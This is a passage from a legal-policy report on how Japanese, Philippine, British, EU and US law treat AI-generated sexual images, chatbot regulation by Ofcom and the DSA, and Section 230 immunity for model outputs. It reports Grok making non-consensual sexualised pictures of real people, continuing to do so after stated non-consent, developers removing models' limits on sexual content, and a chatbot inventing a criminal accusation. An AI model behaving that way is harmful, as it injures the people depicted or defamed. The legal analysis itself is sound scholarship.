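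Japan's child pornography law does not cover a realistic image of an invented child, so the offence of possessing child pornography for one's own sexual interest, punished since 2015, does not apply. That leaves the obscenity offence in Article 175, which does not punish making a picture or keeping it for oneself. Japanese publishers routinely avoid Article 175 by blurring the genitals, and a seller of AI images could do the same. A collector of real images can also claim that they are AI-made, which becomes harder to disprove as generators improve.

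The gap is partly deliberate. When legislators revised the law in 2014, they dropped a proposal to study whether manga and animation contribute to abuse, after artists and publishers objected. But an image that looks like a photograph differs from a comic, and a legislature can cover such images without treating comics the same way, as the British statute does.

The Philippines chose a much broader definition. Republic Act 11930, passed in 2022, includes computer-generated and "digitally or manually crafted" images of a person who is made to appear to be a child. It covers visual, audio and written material. The Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009, which the 2022 Act replaced, already had very similar wording about images, so that wording was not written with today's image generators in mind. Henry Aguda, who ordered the Philippine block on Grok, cited the 2009 Act, although the 2022 Act would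 have been a better choice.

Naming computer-generated images in the definition gives users fair notice and leaves a court little to interpret. But the definition puts a crude cartoon in the same category as a film of a real assault, and it does not require proof that an image is obscene or lacks artistic value. An American court would probably strike down such a law for the reasons given in *Ashcroft*.

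### What the numbers count

The IWF found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. It put about two-thirds of them in the most severe category. An analyst watched each video and judged it realistic enough to be criminal under British law. The total depends partly on where analysts looked, though that could hardly explain such a large increase. Because British law does not distinguish altered images of real children from images of invented ones, the total includes both, so nobody can use it to estimate how many of the videos would be child pornography in Japan.

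NCMEC instead counts reports, mostly from technology companies, and one report may contain many files or none that turn out to be illegal. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), by NAAG, the American association of state attorneys general, gives about 36.2 million reports for 2023, of which only about 4,700 involved generative AI. The number with an AI connection rose to 67,000 in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025.

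Much of that last increase came from scans of AI training data, not from people generating images. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, and Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the great majority came from Amazon, which had found matches with known abuse images in data it had gathered to train AI models. Amazon said it had removed the material before training. Because these reports concern pictures of real children that were already circulating, the total is a poor measure of how many synthetic images people make. It is better evidence that material collected from the internet for AI training can contain images of real abuse.

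### Real abuse in the training data

The central reason for the *Ashcroft* decision could be undermined if a model learned from photographs of abused children, because its pictures of invented children may then depend on real victims. Judge Lee raised this possibility in his separate opinion, citing research that found hundreds of abuse images in LAION-5B, a major training dataset made up of links to images. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of it. He also suggested that a market for AI-made images might increase demand for real ones to train on, which would bring back the concern behind *Osborne*.

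The argument has to establish at least one of the two harms in *Ferber*. One was that an image is a record of a child's abuse. A picture from a general-purpose model usually isn't such a record, because the model learned from an enormous number of images and the result may not resemble any victim. An exception would be a picture that reproduces a training photograph closely enough for someone to recognize the child, but that picture would show an identifiable minor, so the existing definition of child pornography could cover it without a new theory.

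The other harm was the financial incentive to abuse children. The LAION links were collected automatically from web pages, so nobody had paid for abuse images or asked for more. A general model can also combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about adult pornography, so it might still produce new abuse images even if every such image were removed from its training data. The incentive is much more plausible when offenders fine-tune a model on pictures of a particular victim or on a collection of abuse images, because anyone who wants better results has a reason to seek out more real material.

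So the objection is fairly strong against specially trained models and weak against general ones. It would also be hard to use in court, because prosecutors would have to show which version of a model the defendant used, what was in its training data and how that data contributed to his pictures. In Anderegg's case, prosecutors had conceded that there was no link to an actual child, and Lee said the record was insufficient to decide the issue. The wording of the federal definition is another difficulty, because it covers an image whose production "involves the use of a minor", whereas training a model on an old photograph uses only a picture of the minor. Treating the two as the same would extend a criminal statute by analogy.

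Even if a court accepted the link, the user may not be the right person to hold responsible, because most people who use an image generator do not know what it was trained on. It makes more sense to prosecute the person who knowingly collected the abuse images, and possessing them is already a crime.

### The prompt and the model

None of these laws is limited to individuals, and the "any person" in section 1466A can be a company. In the United States, Section 230's immunity for hosts does not block federal criminal prosecutions. The main difficulty in prosecuting a company is proving its state of mind. Section 1466A requires that the defendant act "knowingly", and an English court held in *R v. Smith and Jayson* (2002) that making an indecent image requires a deliberate act by someone who knows that the image is, or is likely to be, indecent. A user who asks for a sexual picture of a child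 knows what he wants, and the prompt may survive as evidence. Anderegg allegedly described his method to the minor in Instagram messages.

The company behind the model often knows only that some users will try to make such images. In Anderegg's case it could not have seen his prompts, because he ran Stable Diffusion on his own laptop. A company that runs an online generator faces more legal risk, since it receives every request and may store every result. Once it learns that a particular image is on its servers, it can no longer claim to possess the image unknowingly. American law also requires online services to report apparent child pornography to NCMEC when they learn of it, so a company that complies supplies evidence against its users.

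Prosecutors could try to treat the model itself as the illegal object. The American and British definitions both include stored data that can be converted into an image. That wording suits a compressed picture file, from which software recovers one particular picture. A model can generate many different pictures, most of them innocent, and does not ordinarily contain any of them. In a copyright case brought by Getty Images, the English High Court held in November 2025 that Stable Diffusion's model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. A criminal court would have even more reason to avoid stretching the definition. British ministers proposed a separate offence for AI tools designed to make abuse images.

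A developer who deliberately adapts a model for this purpose is in a weaker legal position, like the defendants in Shanghai and Yuyao who removed their systems' limits on sexual content. If he trained it on abuse images he knew were real, prosecutors could charge him with possessing those images without having to prove that the model ever produced anything.

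## Does online safety law written for social networks cover a chatbot?

Britain's Online Safety Act covers a sexual deepfake that Grok posts on X, but mostly doesn't cover the same picture if Grok makes it in a private chat. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a similar limit. Both laws regulate how companies run their services, so a regulator does not have to prove, as a prosecutor would, that somebody at the company knew about a particular picture. The regulator only has to show that the company did too little about a risk it should have foreseen. This approach suits generative AI rather well, but only when the chatbot belongs to a kind of service the law covers.

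### Three ways into the British Act

On 3 February, three weeks after opening an investigation of X, Ofcom (2026) published a statement on the scope of its powers. It explained that the Act broadly regulates user-to-user services, search services and services that publish pornographic content. If a chatbot fits none of these descriptions, its provider has no duties under the Act.

Under section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), a user-to-user service is one on which users can encounter content from other users. A service qualifies if it has a function that allows this sharing, even if nobody uses it, and regardless of the proportion of content that is shared. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) applies this definition to apps with a group chat where several people talk to a chatbot together, and to apps that let people create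 chatbot characters and offer them to others. Ofcom wrote the letter after users of one platform made chatbots that imitated dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

A search service lets people search more than one website or database. One example in the letter is a chatbot that answers a health question with live results from advice sites and patient forums. A chatbot that answers only from what its model learned in training does not search any websites or databases.

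The pornography rules in Part 5 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* apply to pictures, video and audio that the provider itself publishes or displays. Content counts as pornographic if it is reasonable to assume that someone produced it solely or mainly for sexual arousal. The drafters clearly considered generative AI here, because section 79 expressly includes content that an automated tool generates "in response to a prompt by a user", even if only that user sees it, and only briefly.

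The duty is narrow, however. The provider must use age checks that are "highly effective" at identifying children, and must keep a record of how it does so. Part 5 does not require it to find out whether the woman in the picture consented. Part 5 also exempts content that consists only of text, so it would not have required an age check for the written sexual chats that led to prison sentences in Shanghai.

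### The private chat

According to Ofcom's statement, the Act does not cover a chatbot app if users can talk only to the chatbot and the app never searches the web and cannot produce pornography. Most popular chatbots fail at least one of these conditions, but the Act still does not cover everything they produce. A picture that a chatbot creates without searching the internet is generally covered only if it is pornographic or if users can share it with other users of the chatbot.

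The rules can therefore cover some of an app's answers in a conversation and not others. If a person asks about headaches and the chatbot searches several health sites, the duties on search services apply to the answer, but they no longer apply if the model answers a follow-up question from its training. Mark Bunting, an Ofcom official, acknowledged that chatbots such as ChatGPT are in a grey area and said the regulator's approach was "case by case", according to MLex.

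In its 2024 letter, Ofcom says that whatever a user-made chatbot produces is user-generated content. The Act therefore covers what a companion character says to a teenager in private if another user wrote the character, but may not if the company wrote an identical one. The teenager could hardly tell the difference and would be in the same danger.

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) mentions reports of chatbots encouraging people to harm themselves or take their own lives. Such a message can do harm without being shared. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that about two-thirds of adults use chatbots, that children use them more, and that both groups turn to them for companionship. Private chats are plainly no longer a marginal case, but these figures do not show how many conversations fall outside the Act, because many chatbots search the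 web, which can bring them within it.

Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the making of illegal images with standalone Grok. It was still examining whether xAI had broken the age-check rules in Part 5 and demanding answers from the company about risk. Ofcom's lack of power was limited to one kind of conduct, so Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, is too broad when it summarises Ofcom's statement as placing xAI outside its jurisdiction.

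Someone who uses standalone Grok to make a sexual picture of a child commits a crime by possessing it. Oddly, xAI's duty under the online safety rules in that setting would be to make sure that children could not see the picture.

Ofcom's reasoning leaves unclear whether the law covers content that users could share but haven't. Users of standalone Grok can share a conversation by link, which could make it a user-to-user service, since section 3 requires only a function that allows sharing. But the duties about illegal content apply only to particular content that another user "may" encounter by means of the service. The body of Ofcom's statement refers to pictures that users "can" share, while a note at the end refers to content that users do share with each other. The first wording would bring in most chatbots with a share button. Ofcom probably meant the second, which explains why it left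 private pictures alone.

Here is how the Act would apply to a realistic nude that someone makes from a woman's holiday photograph without her consent.

| Where the user makes the picture | Status of the picture under the Act | Duties of the company |
|---|---|---|
| In a public reply from @Grok on X | User-generated content, on Ofcom's approach | X must assess the risk, take proportionate steps to prevent such pictures and remove them quickly |
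| In a private chat with standalone Grok | Provider pornographic content, if it is pornographic at all | xAI must keep children from seeing it |
| In a group chat inside a chatbot app | User-generated content | The app's provider has the same kinds of duty as X |
| On the user's own computer, before posting it on X | None until the user posts it, then user-generated content | X has its usual duties about the post; the model's developer has none |

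Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence for the user to create the picture in any of these settings. That change gave Ofcom no new power over standalone Grok. Making an act criminal does not by itself require the company that supplies the tool to do anything about it.

### Whose content is an @Grok reply?

Ofcom treats pictures from the @Grok account as content X has to deal with. Because the account belongs to a chatbot rather than a member of the public, reaching that conclusion under the statute takes an extra step. Section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* provides two ways to take that step.

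Under the Act, content counts as a user's if it was generated "by means of software or an automated tool applied by the user". Someone who tells @Grok to undress a woman is fairly obviously applying a tool. The bot itself could also count as a user, but only if nobody controls it for the provider of the service. That test is harder to apply because xAI operates @Grok, while the provider of X is a different company in the same group, X Internet Unlimited Company. Lawyers could dispute whether xAI runs the bot on that company's behalf.

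X would gain little from winning that argument. The companies' argument in Canada, that users bear the main responsibility, would help Ofcom in Britain, because the illegal content duties there apply to content that comes from users. To escape those duties, X would have to say that it published the picture itself, which would be an odd position for a social network to take.

The Act has a firmer rule about control for identifying the provider of other kinds of service, such as a pornography site. Section 226 treats a person who makes a generating tool available on a service as controlling what the tool generates. The court in Yuyao reached a similar conclusion only after hearing arguments about who had chosen the characters and written the prompts. But the British rule helps to decide who must carry out the age checks, and does not make anyone guilty of a crime.

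### What happened to the X case

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X replied in time, as did xAI. On 12 January Ofcom (2026) announced a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content, taken appropriate steps to prevent intimate image abuse and CSAM, removed illegal content quickly and considered privacy law. The investigation also covers whether X had assessed the risks to children and kept pornography away from them. Ofcom judges whether a company's precautions were good enough and does not order the removal of particular posts.

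X's weakest point may be the risk assessment. Since 16 March 2025 the Act has required companies to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of illegal content, and to update it before making a significant change to their service. That duty was in force before @Grok could edit pictures, and well before the "Edit Image" button appeared. If X added the button without a new assessment, Ofcom could find a breach without classifying any pictures. X might reply that the button was not a significant change, because users could already do the same thing by typing a request. But a button on other people's photographs encourages a use that many users would not have thought of.

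The duty also comes at the right time, because it requires a company to think about the pictures before anybody makes them. A removal duty applies only after a picture exists, which on X meant after strangers had seen it.

By 15 January X had said it had introduced measures to stop the @Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this and continued its investigation. Simmons & Simmons thought the new limits would reduce X's future legal risk but not settle its liability for the earlier period, and expected Ofcom to ask why X had not built them in from the start. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced in February that its researchers would test X and Grok on X with their own accounts and devices. By then the UK's privacy regulator had opened a separate investigation of X and xAI.

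On 14 October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reported that, in certain circumstances, accounts X had not verified as belonging to adults could still view age-gated pornography on the platform. The flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case, and X fixed it immediately after Ofcom raised it.

Ofcom then set aside the parts of the case about what children could see on X, which covered children's risk assessments, children's safety and complaints about content harmful to children. It made no findings on them and said it might return to them. The case still covered sexualised images of children, because CSAM is illegal content whoever sees it.

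Ofcom still has to decide whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took proportionate steps to prevent it, removed it quickly and gave people a workable way to report it. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X failed, it must issue a provisional notice and hear X's response before making a final decision. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year. As of 5 December, the case remains open and Ofcom has published no provisional notice or decision.

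After nearly eleven months, Ofcom's investigation has produced a repair to X's age checks but no ruling on the deepfakes. Ofcom had warned in February that such cases typically take months. This one has taken this long partly because Ofcom began with little knowledge of the product. Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that his staff did not know what Grok had done with nudification until the investigation began, and that "it just appeared" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

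Cheshire also said that Ofcom was in court that week against 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X. A regulator that expects such a challenge will want to be sure of its evidence, particularly on a point as new as the status of an AI reply. He said that X was among the companies that had changed their behaviour, and that Ofcom may ask the government for more powers when it reaches the limits of the Act.

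The change at X was incomplete, though. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images on request, even when users said that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A slow investigation does more harm when the company has not stopped the practice, because people can keep making and posting the images until there is a decision.

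### Novi and the age check

Three days after opening the X case, Ofcom (2026) began investigating Novi Ltd, whose website Joi.com offers AI companions. The service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in Britain.

Ofcom suspects that Novi did not use effective age checks to keep children away from pornography on its site, Joi.com, and did not properly assess whether children were likely to use it. *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) cites sections 12 and 36 of the Act. Section 12 protects children on user-to-user services, so Ofcom is evidently treating Joi.com as one rather than relying on the Part 5 rules about a provider's own pornography. Ofcom does not say which feature makes Joi.com a user-to-user service, but going by the 2024 letter, letting users talk to characters written by other users would be enough.

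The case page lists the investigation as open, with no decision. If Ofcom finds a breach, recent fines give a rough idea of what might follow. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering a request for information. The company introduced age checks.

Age checks are the part of the Act that Ofcom can most easily enforce against AI services, because it does not need to establish who made a picture or whether anyone shared it. But enforcing them can penalise a company without addressing the main harm it causes. By January 2026 Ofcom had fined a nudification site, which turned ordinary photographs into nude ones, because its age checks were not robust. An identical site with robust age checks would have complied with that duty, regardless of the harm to the women in the photographs.

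*Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026), a comparison of the X and Novi cases by the law firm Katten, concludes that Ofcom is applying the Act to AI services as forcefully as to traditional platforms. This is fair for those two companies, but both fell under the Act because of features that a social network or a pornography site also has. Katten also asks whether an Act designed mainly for user-generated content suits AI-generated abuse. The harder cases are those in which Ofcom has not been able to open an investigation.

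### Blocking as a last resort

British law also allows blocking, but no minister could have used it as quickly as Indonesia's or Malaysia's did. Ofcom has to apply to a court, and can do so only in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance. A lesser order makes other businesses, such as payment companies or advertisers, withdraw their services from the site. Under section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can seek a block only if it considers that such an order has failed to prevent significant harm to people in Britain, or would probably fail. The court then has to be satisfied that blocking is appropriate and proportionate.

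These safeguards require an independent decision and a less intrusive measure first, much the same protections that critics found missing from Indonesia's rules. They also make a block on X very unlikely. X had announced changes by mid-January, which made continuing non-compliance harder to show. Ofcom said in its February statement that it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely because they could affect freedom of expression.

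Standalone Grok is easier to block than the @Grok account on X, but there are fewer grounds under British law for blocking it. In Southeast Asia, access providers could block standalone Grok but could not block @Grok without blocking X. In Britain, the law on illegal images covers @Grok through X but does not cover standalone Grok. A British court can block only a regulated service, so it might block standalone Grok for letting children see pornography, but not for making nude images of women without their consent.

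### Systemic risk in the European Union

The DSA puts its heaviest duties on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X is one of them. Under Article 34, such a platform must look for "systemic risks" at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, gender-based violence and harm to minors. The risks may come from the design or functioning of the service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", or from how people use it. The platform must also assess these risks before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on them.

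Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks. One example it gives is labelling generated or manipulated pictures of real people that viewers could mistake for genuine ones. Labels are useful against a fake video of a politician, but they do little for a woman in a fake nude, who is humiliated even if every viewer knows that it is fake.

On paper, this duty fits Grok on X well. It covers the platform's own systems as well as its users' posts, so the European Commission can examine the picture editor without first deciding whether a reply belongs to the user or the bot. But the duty applies only to companies that run very large platforms, and the DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for users and spreads it to the public. A chatbot that answers one person in private does not do that. If it searches the web, it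 might come under the separate rules for very large search engines, which is roughly the British position.

The Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok on 26 January 2026. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, a law firm's briefing, explains that national regulators can therefore no longer act under the DSA on the same suspected breaches. Having one authority handle the case for the whole EU avoids conflicting decisions, but national regulators cannot step in if the Commission is slow. The Commission had already fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for breaking the DSA's transparency rules.

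The European Commission has still not decided the Grok case, but its preliminary findings against Meta on 3 December 2026 give a fairly good idea of what a case about risk duties involves. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures. The Commission provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed how likely and how serious the scams were, and had not taken effective measures against them. The risk had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. Meta can now inspect the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

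The Meta proceedings began in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. The Grok case is just over ten months old, so it is not late by comparison, but a similar pace would mean a long wait for people whose pictures appeared on X last winter.

### The missing chatbot

X's risk reports may be the best evidence against it. For a forthcoming study, the legal scholar Vergnolle examined the three annual reports that X has produced under the DSA and found that none mentions Grok as a possible risk. Meta had at least identified the scams in its reports.

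Vergnolle examined whether X could leave Grok out of its risk assessment by studying how the companies and their products are connected. She distinguishes three variants of Grok and concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. She wants the Commission to use the case to define "related system", because a platform that may choose what to report on can leave out its riskiest product.

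One answer X could give is that a separate company, xAI, develops Grok and runs the @Grok account. This is a weak argument for the chatbot inside X. The DSA covers systems related to a service regardless of who owns them, and a tool that posts in X's threads and edits X users' photographs is very closely related. The argument is much stronger for the standalone app. If someone makes a picture there and uploads it to X, X has to consider the risk from the upload, as it would with a picture from any other company's tool. It is less clear why X should have to assess pictures that never leave the app.

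X could also argue that a report it finished before late December 2025 could not have covered the "Edit Image" button. But @Grok had been generating and editing pictures for months by then, and the duty to assess important new functions also applies between annual reports. X would have to argue that none of these changes was likely to have a critical impact. That would be hard to defend after the millions of images that followed in January, although the Commission should judge the decision by what X could have known at the time.

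X could also argue, with some justification, that its reports covered child abuse images and other illegal content whatever tool people used to make them, since a risk report cannot list every piece of software. But the reports' conclusions weaken that argument. Vergnolle quotes one in which X calls CSAM a "highly adversarial area" yet still classes its spread as a "low risk item". She also found that the reports treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of age checks and children's access to the platform, but checking users' ages does not protect a child whose photograph an adult alters.

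The second half of the duty, reducing the risk, is harder to judge from outside. Vergnolle cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users worldwide in the final quarter of that year. People outside the team may also have worked on the problem, however. The team's size matters under the DSA only if Grok is part of X or related to it, and the whole case depends on that question.

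Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed new provisions, such as the EU's ban on nudification tools that took effect this week, more than it needed vigorous enforcement of existing ones. Her argument is strong for Grok inside X. But the risk duties do not apply to a small nudification app with no social network attached, so enforcing them would not help against it.

### Sharing and making

The British and European laws are worded quite differently, but both depend mainly on whether content can pass from one user to others. The clearest exception is the British age-check rule for generated pornography, which protects the viewer rather than the person depicted. Newer measures also focus on sharing between users. In September, Ofcom (2026) told companies that within weeks they must be ready to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from circulating among their users.

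Legislators had reasons to regulate what people share rather than what they make in private. A fake nude that thousands of people see usually does more harm than one that stays on its maker's phone. A law that made companies police everything people produce in private could also require them to read many innocent conversations, and few people would want the maker of a word processor to have that duty.

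The comparison with a word processor is limited because a chatbot writes the text or draws the picture itself. Its provider can refuse a request before there is anything to share, often without a human reading the conversation. A social network that receives the finished picture can only try to block it at upload or remove it afterwards. Current online safety law therefore places most of its duties after the material has been made, when they are less effective.

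A British chatbot company can avoid the Online Safety Act by removing group chats and user-made characters, switching off web search and refusing to make pornography. Refusing pornography would be an improvement by the Act's own standards, but switching off web search would probably make the chatbot's answers less accurate. Once the service was outside the Act, Ofcom could not regulate how it answered a teenager who asked about suicide, at least until the government's plans to bring more chatbots into the Act take effect.

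## Is the provider a host or the author of what its model produces?

American courts will probably treat a provider as at least partly the author of a falsehood its chatbot invents or a nude its image generator draws. The provider would then lose its immunity under Section 230, which protects hosts and often ends lawsuits over online content at the start. A few trial judges have reasoned this way about AI-written text, but no appeals court appears to have decided the question. It matters most to people who want compensation, because online safety regulators judge a company's precautions in general. A woman harmed by one picture usually has to sue, and Section 230 is likely to be the first obstacle.

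### Twenty-six words from 1996

The central sentence of Section 230 prevents courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". In *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Brown gives the usual example that if she defames someone on Facebook, she is responsible and Meta is not.

The sentence was a response to two New York rulings. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it carried without reviewing it. In 1995 another court held its competitor Prodigy liable for a user's post, because Prodigy moderated its message boards and so resembled a publisher. A company that tried to keep its boards decent therefore risked more liability than one that ignored them. Congress was then debating the Communications Decency Act, which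 would make it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden proposed Section 230 to let companies moderate without becoming liable for everything they missed. The Supreme Court struck down the act's main indecency provisions in 1997, but Section 230 survived.

An online chatbot easily counts as an interactive computer service, because the definition in *47 USCS § 230* covers any system that lets multiple users reach a computer server. It is harder to show that the chatbot's output comes from "another information content provider", as immunity requires. *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A company can therefore be a host for one sentence on a page and a content provider for the next.

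The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* points out that nobody clearly fits this definition when a chatbot makes up a claim about a public figure. The user started the conversation but did not write the claim, the developer did not produce that particular reply, and the model is not a legal person. But the definition is based on responsibility, and a company can be responsible for words that none of its employees chose. The phrase "in part" also allows for several content providers, so the company could still be one even if the user is responsible too.

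### Material contribution

Courts had to decide how much a company can help with someone else's content before it counts as a co-developer of that content. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2008. The website required people looking for shared housing to disclose their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to filter listings. The court held that the site had no immunity for this questionnaire, because a service develops unlawful content when it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". The site kept its immunity for a blank box where users could write whatever they liked.

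The amount of work a company does is not decisive. The court explained that a website can correct a user's spelling and remain immune, but if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a painting, it becomes responsible for the resulting accusation.

The result of this test depends on the kind of output. Suppose a newspaper falsely reports that an accountant took a bribe, and a chatbot quotes the sentence word for word with a link. The newspaper supplied the accusation, so immunity should apply, much as it does to an extract in search results. The statute expressly covers makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content".

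Suppose the newspaper correctly reports that the accountant was a witness at a bribery trial, and the chatbot's summary says she was convicted. Only the model supplied the defamatory part, the conviction. The word "digest", which the provider could cite in its defense, helps to identify which software counts as a service, but it does not make the newspaper the source of something it never printed. Krista Baughman, in the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, argues that immunity should fail whenever the plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist in any form before the chatbot published it. Some defenders of immunity say that a model merely rearranges other people's words. Baughman replies with an argument from the law professor Eugene Volokh that people also compose sentences from words they have met elsewhere and can still commit libel.

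A ruling about the data broker LiveRamp offers some support for treating the provider as the author. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the court held LiveRamp to be the information content provider of the dossiers it compiled about people and sold. However, LiveRamp set out to make those dossiers, while no provider wants its chatbot to invent a criminal conviction.

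A Georgia trial court has already ruled on a false summary of this kind. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely wrote that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, but under ordinary defamation law. The journalist had not believed the summary, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

An image made from a user's photograph is the hardest of these cases. In the holiday picture example, the provider's model generated a body that was not in the photograph. The harmful idea came entirely from the stranger's request, which resembles the text typed into the blank box at Roommates.com, but that website only displayed what people typed. If @Grok had only displayed the words "remove her clothes", the woman would have been insulted, but the nude picture she would sue over would not exist.

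### Is a generator a neutral tool?

The best argument for immunity is that a generator treats every request alike and the user alone decides whether to ask for something unlawful. Courts have long protected "neutral tools" that people misuse. The lawyer Jess Miers argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT on similar grounds, because its output depends on the user's prompt and on material written by others. She also worried that lawsuits would crush smaller developers. The data privacy lawyer Collin Walke expects courts to keep extending the immunity as far as they can. He told Fortune (2025) that some courts have excused companies from responsibility for what an algorithm returns if the algorithm is "content neutral".

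A company can treat all requests neutrally and still create content, just as a ghostwriter who accepts every commission still writes the books. Grok's neutrality is also in dispute. Two state attorneys general allege that xAI built a "spicy mode" to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

The opposing argument is that the model composes the content, so there is no other content provider for the immunity to refer to. Brown reports that Cox, who helped write the section, takes this view. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a 2023 hearing, saying that AI now produces polemics, which goes "beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" (GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*). Neither statement binds a court, and a legislator's later opinion is fairly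 weak evidence of what Congress enacted in 1996. But their reading fits the statute's words better. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, a law review article, predicts that courts will expressly deny immunity to AI systems that materially contribute to content.

Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to confirm that AI companies have no immunity for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. The bill's failure proves little about whether existing law gives them immunity, because supporters of immunity can say that Hawley saw a need to change the law, and opponents can answer that he only wanted to clarify it.

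### The scam advertisements

The most useful ruling so far, in *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertisements. Swindlers had used Facebook and Instagram to promote cheap Chinese shares, then sold them once victims had pushed up the price. The victims alleged that Meta's advertising tool had used generative AI to write some of the false text and make some of the images. On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court for Northern California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the swindlers' input, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

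On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a very similar case in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. In his view, a tool that spreads other people's lies more widely is neutral, but one that writes new lies is not. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests that *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 does not cover anything a model adds to what its sources or the user supplied. On that reading, the immunity covers neither the false conviction nor the nude picture.

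*Bouck* has limits as a precedent. The judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and other trial judges need not follow him. The plaintiffs also lost in the end. In June Judge Seeborg held that if Meta had helped to make the false statements, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars state-law class actions of that kind. Another judge dismissed two related cases in July for the same reason. Goldman calls this a familiar pattern, in which the argument that defeats Section 230 then defeats the rest of the case. The bar in these cases depends on securities law, so it would not stop a woman from suing over a fake nude.

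A plaintiff who defeats the immunity must still prove that the company did something wrong. Meta told the judge that software had reviewed the advertisements and no human had looked at them. The judge found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman fairly criticizes him for passing too quickly over the question of when a machine can be said to know something.

A company does not lose its immunity just by using AI. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which the same California court let X keep its protection although it used generative AI to moderate posts. This is consistent with *Bouck*, because X used the AI to decide what to do with users' posts, not to write them. The overall trend is against the companies, at least early in a case, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin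 and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

### The suits against xAI

No reported ruling in the private suits over Grok's images has decided whether Section 230 protects xAI. The parties have spent much of 2026 arguing about where to hold the cases and whether the plaintiffs must give their names.

| Who is suing | Court | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Four adults, for a proposed class | Federal court in San José, California | The judge declined to pause the case or move it to Texas |
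| Five young people, for a proposed class | Federal court in Northern California | They added two plaintiffs and a second defendant in July 2026 |
| Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Elon Musk | Federal court in New York, which ordered a transfer to Texas | The judge refused in July to delay the transfer while she challenged it |
| Two Arkansas families | Federal court in Arkansas | They filed in July 2026 |
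| A British Labour MP | High Court in London | The claim was pending in July 2026 |

The lead plaintiff in San José, a South Carolina woman, posted a clothed photograph of herself on X on 2 January. The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy*. Another plaintiff counted at least six altered pictures in two days, and a third, a man, had posted a photograph of himself without a shirt. The fourth says that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child. Those pictures never appeared on X, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), so in her case xAI was not hosting anything for the public.

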